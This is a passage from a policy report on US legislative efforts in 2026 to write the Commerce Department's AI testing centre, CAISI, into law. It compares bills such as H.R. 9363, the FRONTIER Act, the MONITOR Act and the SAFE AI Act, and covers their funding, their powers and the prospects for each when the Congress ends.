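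Supporters also expect a permanent office to recruit more easily. This is plausible, since researchers who can earn far more at an AI company have little reason to join an office that may not exist in a year. But a law that only establishes the office would not raise their pay. IFP bases its estimates on a salary of about $195,000 for technical staff and says that senior researchers would need more than the top of the normal federal scale. Candidates who saw Burns lose the job in four days might also worry more about the White House's opinion of a former employer than about the center's legal status.

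The main counterargument is that a statute of this kind gives the center no power over anyone. Transformer points out that nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. S. 4178 would not have created one. No act of Parliament established the British government's AI Security Institute, and it has no regulatory powers, but it has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff. It also appears to have more influence within its government, where its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is the prime minister's AI adviser. When Anthropic and OpenAI described the vulnerabilities that outside testers had found in their mid-2026 models, they listed several from the British institute and none from CAISI.

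The comparison with Britain shows that an institute can have influence without a statute. It does not show that CAISI would do as well with more money alone, because Britain's system of government differs from the American one. Congress could also write a stronger law than S. 4178. It could require CAISI to publish its findings, other agencies to consult CAISI before they restrict a model, or developers to submit their models for testing. Each of those provisions would be harder to pass than a section that establishes an office and lists its duties.

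## The 2026 bills and where the law stands

As of 6 December 2026, no act of Congress establishes the center. The Commerce Department still runs it as an office under NIST's general powers. Its initials have been CAISSI since September, but the bills in Congress use CAISI.

Members of Congress proposed at least seven measures in 2026 that would write the center into law or set up an AI regulator in the Commerce Department. The most modest, H.R. 9363, would leave the center's work much as it is, and a House committee approved it without a dissenting vote. The most ambitious would let the government stop a company from releasing a model.

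### The AI Security and Innovation Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, who had said in February 2025 that he would try again to codify the institute, sponsored H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act. The House Science Committee approved the bill at a meeting on 25 June 2026. The committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), prepared for that meeting, would add a section 5304 to the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which gave NIST its AI mission. It would require the Secretary of Commerce to establish a Center for AI Security and Innovation in NIST within 60 days of enactment. The new name would keep the initials CAISI.

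This wording is good evidence that Congress has not codified the center. The relevant title of the 2020 act ends at section 5303, and H.R. 9363 would add "the following new section" after it. If the center already had its own section, the drafters would have amended that section, as they did with the act's existing definition of artificial intelligence. They would also have had no reason to give the secretary 60 days to establish the center.

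The text requires the secretary to establish "a center" and doesn't mention the one NIST already has. The secretary would presumably comply by renaming the existing office. The drafters seem to have had that office in mind, because the entry they wrote for section 5304 in the act's table of contents is still "Center for AI Standards and Innovation".

#### What the center would do

Most of the duties resemble the center's current work. The center would test AI systems for risks to national and economic security, including cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It would also compare American systems with those of foreign adversaries and help NIST's laboratories develop voluntary standards. The director would have 180 days to publish a definition of the systems these duties cover.

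Companies would submit models for testing only by voluntary agreement. The House Science Committee text explicitly gives the director no "regulatory, rule-making, or enforcement authority". It also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the center about it. Obernolte's 2024 bill also included this protection.

Some provisions relate to the center's problems in 2026. The White House would have to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and the director could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. That would help an office that had little part in the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models, although it would not guarantee influence over the result. The text is weaker on publication. The director "may" publish evaluations, so a halt like the one in June would not violate any duty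 to publish. The secretary would have to appoint a qualified director within three months of enactment, but the text gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal.

The text would also let the secretary hire up to 15 technical experts outside the normal federal rules and pay them up to the vice president's salary. The limit is loosely drafted because it covers appointments "under this subsection", which also contains the power to hire the center's ordinary staff, so it could be read to include them too. Roll Call reported that Obernolte offered an amendment to remove the cap on experts, then withdrew it, saying the right number was not yet clear.

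The secretary "may" also study whether to move the center out of NIST, either into another Commerce agency or as a separate agency. If the secretary does the study, the House science committee and the Senate commerce committee would receive it within 30 days. The text does not authorize the move itself.

#### The argument over money

H.R. 9363 would authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. That is twice the maximum appropriators set for CAISI in fiscal 2026, but less than the $27 million the administration requested for fiscal 2027. Obernolte called the figure in his own bill "insufficient" for the number of duties the bill assigned and proposed $100 million a year instead.

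He withdrew that amendment too. According to Roll Call, he said it was "not possible right now" to know how much the center needed, and that members would have a better idea once the bill was ready for the House floor. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin of Texas, also favored more money and promised to work with the sponsors on the amount. But he wanted to authorize the center in a way that "does not undermine future progress on the bill". Babin may have feared that a large figure would lose votes on the floor, where members are less friendly to NIST than those on the committee that oversees it.

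The authority would also be temporary, because Section 5304 would expire five years after enactment. If the bill were enacted in December 2026, the section would expire in December 2031, less than three months into the last fiscal year for which it authorizes money. After that, the commerce secretary would again decide whether to keep the center.

Unanimous approval in committee did not lead to a quick House vote. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that none of those bills had reached the House floor. The June meeting alone had produced several AI bills, including one to write the National AI Research Resource, a shared computing program for researchers, into law.

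### Proposals that would create a regulator

The Senate's main codification bill is S. 3952, the Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026, introduced on 26 February. It succeeds the 2024 bill of the same name but would restore the post of director. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint someone to the post to oversee evaluations of AI systems from the United States and its competitors, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In April, Representative Ted Lieu, Obernolte's Democratic partner on the 2024 House bill, proposed another way to achieve codification in his American Leadership in AI Act.

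#### The Great American AI Act

In June, Obernolte and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of a much broader plan, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Members circulate discussion drafts for comment before they introduce a bill. LawAI says this one took months of negotiation. Obernolte had struggled to find a Democrat who would support overriding state AI laws, and Trahan wrote that the cyber capabilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to join him.

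The 269-page draft would give CAISI a statutory basis and funding, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. DLA Piper found text from the Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) in the draft, so that language could become law even if the Senate bill itself never passes. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says in its *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* that Section 102 "formally establishes CAISI within the Department of Commerce". This would take the center out of NIST. The draft would authorize $100 million a year, the same amount Obernolte proposed for H.R. 9363 that month.

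CAISI would need the extra money because it would start licensing private auditors, called independent verification organizations, to examine AI developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Those developers would have to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks and report accidents to CAISI, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. The article correctly says that the draft would codify the center, which implies that no law has done so yet. But it wrongly says that Howard Lutnick created the center, which he only renamed and redirected.

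Codification is among the less controversial parts of the draft. Overriding state law has drawn much more opposition, some of it from Republicans. The Washington Examiner reported that Representative Chip Roy of Texas called it a "non-starter". Putting the center into such a large package gives it influential sponsors, but also ties it to a dispute unrelated to whether NIST should have an AI testing office.

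#### The FRONTIER Act

The sponsors then moved the draft's rules for advanced AI into a separate bill. Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, on 23 July with five original cosponsors, including Trahan and the Florida Republican Scott Franklin, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It called for independent audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier requirements for larger developers. It was also meant to replace differing state rules with national ones. Baeza Garcia describes the bill as drawn from the Great American AI Act in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (2026).

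A month later the bill was still waiting for a committee vote. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a vote in September and, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face, wanted to add language on containing AI systems.

Trahan has since released a revised version. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that she is still talking to Obernolte but that he is not formally on the new bill. The revision would leave stronger state laws in force, which resolves Roy's objection but gives up what Obernolte had spent months trying to get.

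#### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The bill would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach.

The SAFE AI Act goes further. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline on 19 November and had a discussion draft by early December. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) gives the full name as the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would create civil penalties and emergency power to stop models that pose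 a serious and immediate danger. Beyer said in the same release that the sponsors were still seeking advice on the text.

Under the draft, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. CAISI could require a company to "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep humans overseeing its work. Hashim and colleagues conclude that these powers would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halt orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start.

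#### Whether the regulator would be CAISI

Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act and the revised FRONTIER Act all provide for "a new regulator in the Commerce Department". For the SAFE AI Act, "new" appears to describe the powers more than the office, since they also write that the bill gives its main regulatory powers to CAISI. The revised FRONTIER Act may also rely on CAISI, but this is an inference from the draft behind the original bill, which had CAISI license the auditors. There is less evidence about which office the MONITOR Act would use. A law that gave these powers to a different Commerce office would regulate AI without codifying CAISI.

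| Measure | Where the body would sit | What it could do | Stage reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363, AI Security and Innovation Act | NIST | Test models by voluntary agreement; no regulatory power | House committee approved it on 25 June |
| S. 3952, Future of AI Innovation Act of 2026 | CAISI, under a director the Commerce Secretary appoints | Evaluate American and competing AI systems | Introduced 26 February |
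| Great American AI Act | Commerce Department, outside NIST | License auditors and receive accident reports | Discussion draft, June |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Commerce Department | Oversee outside evaluations and block dangerous models; no binding federal safety standards | First version introduced 23 July; revised since |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department | Approve or refuse the release of advanced models | Introduced 3 December |
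| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department, with powers for CAISI | Test models inside companies and limit how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft |

The stronger bills would address the complaint that nobody has a legal duty to listen to CAISI, but they would also give AI companies far more reason to lobby against codification than H.R. 9363 does.

### The defense bill

A provision on the center could also become law through the yearly defense bill, the NDAA for fiscal 2027. The House passed its version in July by 216 to 212, a narrow margin for a bill that normally has broad support. In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared that version with the one the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved.

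A codifying provision in either version would not itself change the center's legal status, because negotiators could still drop it from the final text, as they did with the 2024 measure. H.R. 9363 would fit easily into an NDAA because it is short, has support from both parties, and would amend a law that Congress originally passed as part of the fiscal 2021 NDAA.

The final NDAA would codify CAISI only if it included words that establish the center, such as a new section 5304. A provision requiring the Defense Department to consult CAISI, for example, would refer to the center without giving it a statutory basis.

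### What happens in January

The present Congress ends at noon on 3 January 2027. H.R. 9363, S. 3952, H.R. 9925 and the MONITOR Act will lapse then, as the 2024 bills did, unless both chambers pass them first. The Great American AI Act and the SAFE AI Act are discussion drafts, which do not lapse. If they are still drafts when this Congress ends, their sponsors would have to introduce them in the new one before any committee could approve them.

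Members can reintroduce a failed bill's text under a new number, so much of the drafting survives, and a committee that has already worked through the text can usually approve it faster the second time. For example, the main section of H.R. 9363 is still headed "Artificial intelligence advancement and reliability", after Obernolte's failed 2024 bill.

The center would stay open even if all of these bills lapsed. It would still need money for fiscal 2027, which Congress provides separately.

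Democrats take over the majority in January. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already called on the new Congress to set AI safety standards, according to Dille's *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (2026). In October, Senator Maria Cantwell, who led the 2024 Senate bill, proposed six principles for laws and executive action on catastrophic risks and other harms from AI (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI*, 2026).

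The change of control should matter less for a bill like H.R. 9363, which members of both parties supported in committee, than for the proposals to regulate companies. Those proposals could get more hearings and votes than they have so far. Trump would still have to sign any of them, unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to override his veto.
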